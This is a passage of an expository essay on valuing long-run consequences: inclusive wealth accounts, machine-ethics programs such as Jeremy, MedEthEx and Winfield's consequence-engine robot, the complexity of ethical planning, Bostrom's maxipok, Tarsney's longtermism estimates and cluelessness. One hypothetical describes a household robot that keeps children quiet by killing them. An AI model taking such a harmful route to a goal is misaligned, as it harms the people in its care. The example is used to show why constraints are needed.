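Arrow and colleagues estimated wealth in five countries for 1995–2000. The figures are now old, but they show what each part of the calculation contributes. The table gives yearly growth per person, before counting improvements in health.

| Country | Wealth, excluding productivity growth | Wealth, including productivity growth | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.92% | 5.63% | 7.60% |
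| India | 0.86% | 2.70% | 3.99% |
| United States | 0.22% | 1.70% | 2.93% |
| Brazil | −0.01% | 0.14% | 0.50% |
| Venezuela | −0.79% | −2.94% | −1.20% |

Wealth including productivity grew more slowly than GDP in every country, but both measures ranked the countries in the same order, and both fell only in Venezuela. Productivity growth, meaning growth in output that the measured stocks don't explain, accounts for 1.48 of the 1.70 points of wealth growth in the United States. Including it also changes Brazil's result from slightly negative to slightly positive.

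Health has an even larger effect. Arrow and colleagues valued longer lives using estimates of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Measured this way, health was worth more than twice as much as all other assets combined. When they included it, Venezuela's wealth per person no longer fell, so whether the country was living beyond its means depended on the value they assigned to a year of life.

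Dividing wealth by population also involves a choice. Arrow and colleagues show that the change in wealth per person has the right sign if the goal is average well-being across all generations and if the economy's development depends only on stocks per person, a condition they call very strong.

The UN Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* continues this kind of accounting, as part of a series that assesses manufactured, human and natural capital. A UN report described in allAfrica's *Investing in Planetary Health Would Deliver Higher GDP, Fewer Deaths, Less Poverty* recommends that governments move beyond GDP to inclusive wealth.

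### Prices, substitutes and thresholds

The theorem is about true shadow prices, but accountants have to estimate them. Arrow and colleagues often used market prices. They valued the non-timber benefits of a hectare of forest at $2,432 in China, Brazil, India and Venezuela, because their source had one figure for all developing countries. Amazon rainforest and a plantation outside Beijing therefore got the same price per hectare for their wildlife, clean water and erosion control. If the prices for nature are too low, as Arrow and colleagues acknowledge, the accounts understate the loss.

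Forecasting future consumption directly doesn't avoid the problem. The World Bank had calculated total wealth by assuming that consumption would grow at a constant rate. Arrow and colleagues object that this assumes a country is sustainable, however fast its forests disappear. Their own method starts from measured stocks, but its prices still depend on forecasts. For example, they assumed that the shadow price of oil would rise by 5 percent a year. Without the gains they counted on its oil, Venezuela's total wealth would have fallen instead of growing.

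Another objection is that gains in one asset may not make up for losses in another. In the five years covered, Brazil lost natural assets worth $69 billion and gained skills worth $1,091 billion, so the accounts show a large net gain. Adding the two assumes that, at the margin, a dollar's worth of one adds as much to later welfare as a dollar's worth of the other, not that schooling can replace any amount of rainforest. If prices were correct, an irreplaceable asset would become extremely expensive as it ran out, but market prices may not rise until it is too late.

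Thresholds are a problem even when every price is correct. Suppose a lake stays clear as long as it contains less than 100 tonnes of phosphorus. It now contains 90 tonnes, and no more is forecast to enter. One extra tonne would do no harm, so its shadow price is zero. A project that adds 11 tonnes then costs 11 × 0 = 0 in the accounts, although it ruins the lake. The theorem still holds because it covers only small changes, but anyone evaluating the project has to predict what happens to the lake and compare total welfare with and without the project.

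Rising wealth also doesn't show that the rise can continue. Arrow and colleagues note that scarce resources, or limits on how far one asset can replace another, may eventually stop a country's wealth from growing.

Dasgupta thinks that disputes over public policy usually come from different beliefs about how the world works, and less often from different values. The prices in wealth accounts can hide such disputes. Two analysts may agree on the discount factor and still price the same wetland very differently because one expects twice as much flooding. Publishing the forecast along with the price lets readers see what the analysts disagree about.

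Fitting a surrogate index requires data on the late outcome, at least for similar people under an earlier policy. Wealth accounting can put a price on effects that nobody has observed yet, but someone has to forecast them. The two methods can be combined. For example, records of older workers' wages help estimate what a year of schooling is worth, and that estimate can serve as a price in the accounts.

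## Machines built to weigh moral consequences

Wealth accounts and surrogate indices produce numbers that people can use to make their own decisions. Researchers in *machine ethics* have tried to build programs that compare actions morally and then recommend one or carry it out. The designer has to decide which consequences count and for how long, or require the user to decide.

### Jeremy's moral arithmetic

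According to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, after subtracting displeasure and counting everyone equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that follows this theory. The user enters each possible action and the people it affects. For each person, the user chooses one of five ratings, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the ratings to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

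Suppose a father can pay for either fireworks or repairs to a damp bedroom. His two children would very likely find the fireworks very pleasurable, which gives 2 × (2 × 0.8) = 3.2. The repairs would very likely be somewhat pleasurable for the one child who sleeps there, which gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Jeremy recommends the fireworks because they have the higher score.

Jeremy doesn't ask how long a pleasure lasts. A fuller version of the calculation does:

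total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

If the father measures duration in days, an evening of fireworks still scores 3.2, but a thousand days with a dry bedroom score 800.

Even with duration included, the user sets the horizon. The father decides which people's pleasures to enter and when each pleasure stops. If the repairs also benefit families who live in the house later, they count only if he thinks to list them. The formula has no discount factor, so any two benefits he expects to last forever both have infinite totals and tie, like the warehouse's stocking policies.

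Jeremy's short scale also limits how much harm to one person can count. A killing that is very likely to succeed lowers the total by at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the victim. If three other people would very likely be somewhat pleased, they add 2.4, so the killing scores 0.8 and ranks above an alternative that scores 0. Including duration would help, because the victim loses decades of life. But Anderson and colleagues point out that even a correct total can be higher for killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. They still think a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people do, because it would do the arithmetic exactly, favour nobody and consider every action. It would need the same information about consequences as a person, though, and Jeremy's user has to supply all of it.

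### A robot that simulates its next move

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that makes its own predictions. Its *consequence engine* is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, which the robot uses to test actions before taking them. Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes the basic loop:

1. The robot lists the actions it could take next.
2. It simulates each one.
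3. It evaluates how safe each predicted outcome is.
4. It blocks the unsafe actions, and its ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

To make the robot protect others, the designers extended the loop so that it looks for the action that minimizes harm to them.

Suppose harm is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (falling into a hole), and a collision scores 4. A person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stays put, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it drives into the person's path, they collide and both score 4. A robot that considered only its own safety would stay put, but one that puts the person's safety first blocks the way. It considers its own safety only when its options are equally safe for the person.

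Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), tested the idea with a second robot in place of the person. Their robot sometimes put itself at risk to keep the other from harm. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, remarks that the robot appears to follow two of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other laws. Winfield doesn't claim that the robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

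The researchers also put two robots in danger at once. Winfield describes a run in which the rescuer dithered between them and saved neither. Repeated planning can produce this behaviour even when every prediction is accurate. Suppose both robots will fall in five seconds, and the rescuer needs four seconds to reach either. The two rescues score the same, so a tiny change in the robots' movements can reverse the rescuer's choice. If it drives left for half a second and then returns, it has four seconds left, just enough to save one. If it switches again after that, it loses both. A rule to continue the current rescue unless another is clearly better would break the tie, whereas simulating further into the future wouldn't.

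A short simulation suits this task because the harm comes quickly and whether the person falls determines the result. The robot doesn't have to consider what the rescued person does long afterward. If the danger developed more slowly, the robot could run into the horizon effect and choose an action that only delays the fall until after the simulation ends.

### The cost of looking further

A robot that compares n single actions needs n simulations, so the work grows linearly with the number of actions. Comparing plans that combine several actions can take far more work. When the effects of the actions add up, a program can score each action separately and keep those with a positive score. But two medicines may each help a patient and be dangerous together, so the program also has to score combinations.

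With four possible actions, each used at most once, there are 15 combinations. The order can matter too, since an anaesthetic is useful before an operation but not after it. If each order counts as a separate plan, the program has to evaluate 64 plans: 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four.

| Possible actions | Single actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
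|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million plans per second, checking the last number of plans would take about 210,000 years. These counts assume that an infallible source gives the program the total value of any plan. A real program also has to predict what each plan will do.

Prediction is harder still when the program can't observe everything that matters. A care robot may know what a patient said but not whether she took her medicine. It then has to plan for every condition she might be in, and decide whether to spend time finding out more. Two results describe how hard it is to find the best plan in such cases:

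- With a finite horizon, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in that class, and computer scientists believe that no method solves all of them quickly.
- With an infinite horizon, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

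Discounting makes the infinite case easier if a nearly optimal plan is good enough. The program can then ignore payoffs beyond some distant step, because their discounted total is tiny, and solve a finite problem, though even that may take impossibly long. Someone who refuses to discount later people's welfare can't use this shortcut.

The same kind of planning problem arises outside morality, for example when a warehouse manager can't see inside sealed pallets. The results concern the hardest cases, and many ordinary cases are small or have a structure that a program can exploit. The results rule out a machine that always finds the best plan, but a machine could still find good plans most of the time, as chess programs find good moves without searching to the end of the game.

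### Why two analyses disagree about duties

If weighing consequences takes so much computation, a machine might do better to follow duties, such as keeping promises or not killing. Researchers disagree about whether this saves any work. Reynolds, in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), concluded that judging actions by consequences and judging them by duties are equally complex. Both take exponential time in the worst case, meaning that each addition to the problem can multiply the work. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020), found that checking duties is linear, while utilitarian evaluation is PSPACE-complete. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), summarize the two results and call them conflicting.

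The two results are compatible on consequences, because any problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time and no known method is always much faster for the hardest ones. They conflict about duties because the two analyses define the task differently.

Lindner and colleagues give each action a moral value of its own. If every action is already labelled, for example as "permitted" or "forbidden", a program can check a fifty-step plan by reading fifty labels, without predicting anything. Their utilitarian test requires much more computation. As they define it in an earlier paper, the agent ought to do whatever leads to the best situation among all the alternatives. A program can easily work out where one plan leads if the effects of each step are certain, but it may have to search an enormous number of other plans to show that none leads to a better situation.

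The comparison is therefore between asking whether a plan is allowed and asking whether it is the best. A utilitarian who asked only whether the outcome was good enough could work through the plan once and compare the result with a threshold. A machine that had to find a permitted plan for reaching a goal, rather than just check one, would also have to search.

Reynolds gives each theory a "satisfaction condition" and measures how long a program needs to meet it. Reading labels would never take exponential time, so his condition for duties must require more, as some duties clearly do. Immanuel Kant's test, for example, asks whether you could want everyone to act on the same principle as you. A program that tried to answer by working out what would happen if everyone did so would again be predicting consequences.

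Even a ban on causing harm takes more computation to check than a list of forbidden acts. Lindner and colleagues found that checking whether a plan satisfies this kind of principle is *co-NP-complete*. A program can quickly confirm a violation once someone points it out, but showing that there is none may require checking a huge number of possibilities.

### Rules and where they come from

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, also worry that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, which seems to put some ethical principles beyond computation. They describe an alternative that engineers might prefer, treating ethics as a set of constraints on what a program may do. The program may never break *hard* constraints but may bend *soft* ones for other goals. They expect such a machine to behave inoffensively as long as it meets only situations that fit the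 constraints its designers predicted.

A machine needs no time horizon to apply a rule that depends only on the act itself. A car can follow one of Allen and colleagues' examples, "Obey posted speed limits", without forecasting. Their rule against ever causing harm to a human being does require a forecast, and therefore a decision about how far ahead to look. How to follow that rule also depends on the setting. A car mostly has to avoid collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways.

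In slides for a 2018 talk, Lindner and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to keep the children quiet while their parents are out, and does so by killing them. A ban on killing excludes this plan however far ahead the robot looks. But the robot could still read the children a story, leave them in front of a screen all evening or lock them in separate rooms. The ban leaves fewer plans to compare, but the robot still needs more rules or a score to choose between them. In other situations, every option breaks a rule. A robot that must never let anyone come to harm can't obey when two people are in danger and it can reach only one.

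Anderson and colleagues took their rules from ethicists. Their second program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program rates each action on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for preventing harm and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2 and −1. The totals favour trying again, 1 to 0. But the ethicists hold that a health care worker should accept a competent adult's fully autonomous decision. Anderson and colleagues thought that fixed weights couldn't express how such duties relate, so MedEthEx learns logical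 rules from examples. After training on four of the 18 possible cases, it had a principle that covered the other 14.

MedEthEx does not have to predict consequences, because people judge the likely harm and benefit before it starts. It also doesn't need to account for the distant future, since it considers only one patient. However, the correct answers came from the intuitions of two published ethicists and the project's own ethicist, so matching them shows only that the program agrees with experts, not that the experts are right. Anderson and colleagues also note that the program can learn only where ethicists agree. The training method MONA similarly relies on an overseer's approval, and both approaches leave the problem of the horizon to the people who judge.

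A machine can also derive rules from outcomes. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations in which each action had a random value between −40 and +40, and compared three programs over 300 decisions. The first tried every action, recorded the values and searched its records for the best action each time. The second repeated any action it found had a positive value, which was faster but led to worse outcomes. The third worked like the first until it found the best action in a situation, then stored that action as a rule. It did as well as the first program with one twentieth of the computation.

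The saving is real, but the simulation leaves out the horizon problem. The programs learn the full value of an action as soon as they take it, so there are no later consequences to predict. They also learn that an action is worth −40 by taking it, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. Once the third program has a rule, it stops comparing actions, so it would keep following the rule even if the situation changed and another action became better.

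### A standard or a procedure

Many consequentialists would accept that no machine or person can calculate all the consequences of an action, but deny that this counts against their theory. They treat consequentialism as a *standard of rightness*, an account of what makes an action right, rather than a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing what to do. Someone who stopped to calculate before every act would often do more harm than someone with good habits, so following habits or rules can be right by the consequentialist standard. Similarly, chess players count pieces as part of their procedure for choosing moves, although the standard they are trying to meet is winning.

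This reply answers the claim that consequentialism must be false because nobody can compute it. A proof that the best plan is hard to find doesn't show that some other plan would be right. But Allen and colleagues also ask how a moral theory can give people enough guidance if we can't turn it into a program. A consequentialist can answer that the theory guides the choice of rules, even if it doesn't guide each act directly. This answer helps only if people can tell which rules have better consequences.

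The distinction is less useful to a machine's designer, because the machine needs a procedure either way. Winfield found it easier to start with consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, he points out that a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. This is consistent with the finding that duties take little computation to check, because that finding assumes someone has already labelled the actions, and Winfield's robot had only a few moving objects to simulate.

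A designer who accepts the consequentialist standard still has to compare procedures by their results, and that comparison needs a time horizon too. Suppose one care robot reports every missed dose to the doctor, while another keeps quiet if the patient asks it to. In the first year, reporting might prevent ten hospital admissions. Over twenty years, patients might learn to hide missed doses from the robot, and the doctor would know less than before. The better procedure may depend on when the comparison stops. Unlike the robot, which has to answer at once, the designer can study thousands of cases over several years before choosing.

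## Indicators for the very long-run future of humanity

Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being for everyone who will ever live, so they have no end date at which to compare outcomes, and most of what they care about may happen thousands or millions of years from now. In a 2014 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that they score the state of civilization the way chess programs score a position.

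The chess formula on Bostrom's slides, much like Shannon's, is a weighted sum of material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. His formula for public policy is a weighted sum of GDP, employment, equality and the environment. For utilitarians he first put a question mark, then replaced it by choosing a single target for humanity and looking for indicators of progress towards it.

### Two ways out of the present

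Bostrom thinks humanity's present condition can last for a while but not forever. Our wealth and technology may fluctuate within a middle range, but we become more likely to leave that range as time passes. If wealth and technology fall too far, humanity dies out, and extinction tends to be permanent. If they rise far enough, humanity reaches *technological maturity*, with nearly every technology that is physically possible, and starts to settle space. Bostrom thinks a civilization spread over many galaxies would probably survive. Because the universe is expanding, such a civilization could reach only a finite amount of resources, which avoids the infinite totals that make endless futures hard to rank.

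Extinction and maturity are *persistent states*, meaning that a world that enters one is unlikely to leave it. They can therefore stand in for the terminal states of a game. Much still happens after a civilization matures, but a planner who can predict that future in outline can assign it a single value and stop looking ahead.

Suppose that every century brings a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of reaching maturity safely. One of these will eventually happen, and the chance that it is maturity is 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. Halving the risk of extinction raises this to 80 percent. Halving both chances leaves it at two thirds and lengthens the wait. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can hover for longer by burning just enough fuel but is stable only on the launch pad or in space.

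### A rough score and its parts

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Examples are extinction and a mature civilization wasting its resources. Bostrom's rule, *maxipok*, is to "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The utilitarian criterion stays the same, and maxipok serves as the evaluation function. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb that will sometimes give the wrong answer.

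Nobody can observe the probability of an OK outcome, so maxipok needs a proxy for it. Bostrom builds one from wisdom, coordination and the order in which technologies arrive. The best futures need a great deal of wisdom, coordination and technology, but he would like people to have enough wisdom and peace before they develop powerful technologies that they don't destroy themselves by accident or in war. He assumes that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, so policy mainly affects the order.

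Bostrom would prefer superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because he thinks superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round. Suppose each carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when it arrives. If superintelligence comes first and removes the second risk, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

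Both histories end with the same technologies, so a score that only counted technologies would rate them equally. A weighted sum like Shannon's also treats technology as either always good or always bad, whereas on Bostrom's account the same invention may help a wise and peaceful world and endanger a divided one.

### Signposts

Bostrom calls an indicator of this kind a *signpost*. He says a good one should be visible from afar, meaning that people can tell whether a particular action raises or lowers it. They should also have strong reason to believe they know whether more of it is better or worse.

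More expected value is better, but knowing this doesn't help anyone see which actions produce more of it. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but nobody knows whether increasing it improves the distant future. A useful signpost has to compromise between how easily people can tell what increases it and how clearly an increase improves the distant future. Bostrom sets aside how much anyone could change each quantity, since it helps to know the right direction first.

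| Bostrom's guess in 2014 | Developments |
|---|---|
| More or faster is better | biological enhancement of human thinking; methods for controlling advanced AI; a long lead for whoever is first to build it; international peace and cooperation; the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good |
| Less or slower is better | computer hardware; AI; nanotechnology; with less confidence, synthetic biology and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) |
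| Unknown | economic growth; preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes |

He reasons that faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might also let people build it without understanding it well. But someone who expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity very soon might want AI as early as possible, so whether faster computers are good or bad depends on the other risks.

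GDP has a positive weight in the policy formula, yet Bostrom finds it very hard to tell whether economic growth is good or bad for the long-run future, and people who have thought hard about it disagree. His example is a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department. The list saves everyone time, but its main effect on the world may be to speed up AI slightly, in which case it might do more harm than good. The value of preventing smaller catastrophes is also uncertain, because a limited disaster may lead people to build safeguards against a larger one, and a civilization that recovered from a collapse might be more careful or less.

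Bostrom presents these signs as tentative guesses, and his own research group disagreed about whole brain emulation. He gives them no weights, so the list can't be used to rank two policies when one speeds up AI and the other reduces cooperation. Some also dispute whether anyone can know such signs.

### How long the difference lasts

Reaching a good state is worth less if the world soon leaves it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney examines attempts to put the world into one lasting state when it would otherwise have been in another. He says their value depends on four things: how much better the intended state is, how much anyone can change its probability, how long it lasts, and how long the alternative would have lasted.

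If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve, which would reduce or eliminate the benefit of having saved humanity. Let a be the yearly chance that a surviving civilization is destroyed, and b the yearly chance that intelligent life appears after an extinction. After t years, survival at the start raises the chance that a civilization exists by (1 − a − b)ᵗ. The benefit therefore shrinks at the combined rate r = a + b, as it would under discounting.

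Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophes slightly raises the chance that civilization will still exist in a thousand years, and Tarsney counts only the benefits after that date.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* estimates in a note how much a $1 million grant would raise humanity's chance of survival. The grant buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in a thousand years. Tarsney's figures imply that devoting the full thousand years of work to survival would raise the chance by one percentage point, so the grant would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

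Suppose humanity stays on Earth, with ten billion people in full health. Each year of survival is worth ten billion life years, and the benefit lasts 1/r years on average, so the expected value of the grant is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰/r = 0.0002/r life years.

| Yearly chance r of losing the benefit | Average duration | Expected value in life years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 145 years | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.2 |
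| 0.0135% | 7,400 years | 1.5 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 200 |
| 0.000002% | 50 million years | 10,000 |

The top row uses the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has an even chance of surviving the century, which was the most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knew of. It also assumes that the danger never declines. Preventing catastrophe matches public health only in the bottom row, where r is one in 50 million. So the people most alarmed about this century have a strong reason to value surviving it only if they expect later centuries to be much safer.

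In another of Tarsney's models, humanity settles space, spreading outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, so its resources grow roughly with the cube of time. In this model, the grant beats public health once r falls below about 0.0135 percent, or one in 7,400. Halving r doubles the value of the grant if humanity stays on Earth, but can multiply it by 16 if humanity settles space, because the benefit lasts twice as long and the later years contain far more people.

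The answer depends just as heavily on how much the money achieves. Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic figures, but he cites in his notes a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On that estimate, $1 million reduces the risk five million times as much as Tarsney assumed, and the grant breaks even on Earth at an r of 10 percent a year. Tarsney warns against taking any of these estimates too seriously.

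Uncertainty about r favours the grant in a way that many people find suspicious. Suppose r has a 99 percent chance of being 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of being 0.000001 percent. The grant is worth 0.2 life years in the first case and 20,000 in the second, so its expected value is about 200, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. With space settlement, much smaller probabilities can dominate the total. Tarsney concludes that the case for concentrating on the far future looks robust for people who accept such gambles, but that for everyone else it may depend on factual claims that are plausible though far from obvious.

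### When survival isn't enough

Bostrom conceded that maxipok goes wrong when some outcomes are worse than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a future of endless torture −1,000. Plan A gives a 90 percent chance of the good future, 9 percent of extinction and 1 percent of torture, so its expected value is 80. Plan B gives an 89 percent chance of the good future and 11 percent of extinction, so its expected value is 89. Maxipok ranks A higher because it compares only the chances of a good future, 90 percent against 89 percent.

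He also conceded that it ignores lasting changes too small to count as catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that such changes can matter as much as survival. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, expected value changes by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

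Maxipok includes only the first term, the value gained by reducing extinction risk, and omits the second, the change in the value of the future if humanity survives. In one example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would permanently make the future 5 percent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If K, the value of the future given survival, starts at 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, although it lowers expected value by 4. Because a world government is a form of international cooperation, the example also casts doubt on international cooperation as a signpost, which seemed to be one of Bostrom's most secure.

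The second term would hardly matter if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures divide roughly this way, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) likewise argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a future of abundance could miss the narrow range of near-best outcomes.

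Value may have an upper limit, though, so that any large and happy civilization comes close to it. MacAskill and Assadi think there is no similar limit to how bad suffering can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one of them less bad could be worth more than preventing extinction.

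Futures might also divide into those with almost no value and those near the maximum if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that, but they point out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a third of the resources go to groups that use them in the best way, the future gets about a third of its possible value, which falls between the two extremes. This argument is strongest if there are only a few groups. With thousands, good and bad uses might average out to a similar total in most futures, and the main difference between futures would again be whether humanity survives.

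In his forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be false. He would compare how often maxipok gives good advice with how often other rules do. This is a fair defence of what Bostrom said in 2014, and a single bad case like the world government doesn't defeat it. Maxipok is also practical, because governments that disagree about the ideal future can still agree not to end the world.

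Cotton-Barratt also thinks the futures don't need to divide so sharply for maxipok to work. He finds it plausible that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value, which would make them existential catastrophes that maxipok already covers. But this makes maxipok harder to apply, because such catastrophes are harder to recognize than extinction. Few people could tell, for example, whether a treaty on asteroid mining will eventually deprive humanity of nine tenths of its potential.

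A different defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything short of extinction fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would support maximizing the chance that civilization survives, which is a narrower aim than maxipok. They also think permanent political arrangements are at least as likely this century as extinction. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against stored originals, and settlers might hold distant star systems against much stronger attackers. In Tarsney's terms, r would be very low for institutions as well as for extinction. That is a judgement about technologies nobody has built yet, so it can't provide a value for r.

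*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes paying attention to any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, treats such work as a complement to preventing catastrophes. One measure in the first paper is to include a clause in each major treaty that requires governments to renew the treaty. Such a clause deliberately raises r, which makes a good treaty less durable but also gives later governments a chance to leave a bad one.

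## The objection that distant consequences cannot be foreseen

Like Bostrom's signposts and maxipok, a renewal clause in a treaty can guide a choice only if someone can tell whether it makes the distant future better or worse. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can. They call this problem *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate grounds for saying which of two actions has better consequences overall.

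In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) pointed out that nobody bases a choice on forecasts beyond a few centuries, and that most people look only days, months or years ahead. But an action may change the universe forever, so anyone who chooses by the near effects is assuming that the later ones won't usually reverse the balance of good and bad. Moore thought that without a reason for this assumption, we couldn't call any action even probably right.

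Moore tentatively suggested that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whatever we do, so the effects of a single action spread out and become trifling. In 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared these effects to ripples on a pond. If Moore and Smart were right, a designer could stop looking ahead after a century or so and treat everything later as equal, as the warehouse manager can when two stocking policies leave the same forty pallets.

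### Small acts and different people

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) rejects the claim that an act's effects fade over time like ripples on a pond. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, you both arrive everywhere at slightly different times, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

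Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the Second World War and the Holocaust were among the consequences of the rescue, and also of whatever led Kühberger's parents to conceive him when they did.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such cases to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument in steps. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so if rightness depends on the total, we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted rightly. A consequentialist couldn't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it also changed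 who would be born ever after. We can tell that he did, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that unforeseen effects usually don't cancel out. Suppose helping the woman has a foreseen benefit of 1, followed by 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independently as likely to be +1 as −1. The sum of the unforeseen effects is on average about 80 away from zero, in one direction or the other, and helping turns out better than walking on in only 50.4 percent of cases. The average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects.

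### When ignorance cancels

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out better, but she denies that we need to know this to decide. We can choose by *expected* value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. Because their probabilities are equal, the two stories add nothing to the difference in expected value. Only the foreseen benefit of 1 is left, so helping has the higher expected value.

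Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle contradicts itself when applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are red and nine other colours.

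Greaves replies that we should restrict the principle rather than abandon it. We rely on something like it when we give a coin an even chance of landing heads, and so do statisticians when they analyse medical trials. Her reply seems right in the dictator example. Each story there has a counterpart that differs only in which act comes first, so the answer doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

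However, the probabilities have to balance exactly. If a dictator would kill a billion people, and helping the woman raised the probability of his birth by one in a billion, the expected loss would be one life, which far outweighs the benefit of helping her. The symmetry argument therefore works only where nobody has even slight evidence that helping makes such outcomes more or less likely.

Where it does work, it also supports following a regular policy. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), the philosopher Joanna Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic, because certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The random walk can illustrate this kind of reply. Over 40,000 acts of help, the foreseen benefits add up to 40,000, while the unforeseen effects have a standard deviation of only 20,000. The policy of helping does more good than harm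 about 98 percent of the time, if the unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls our cluelessness *complex* when we have some reasons to think one act's long-run effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its benefits counts the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population. The children may later have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. We therefore don't know whether the population would grow, and people disagree about whether growth would be good. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure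 on governments to provide it.

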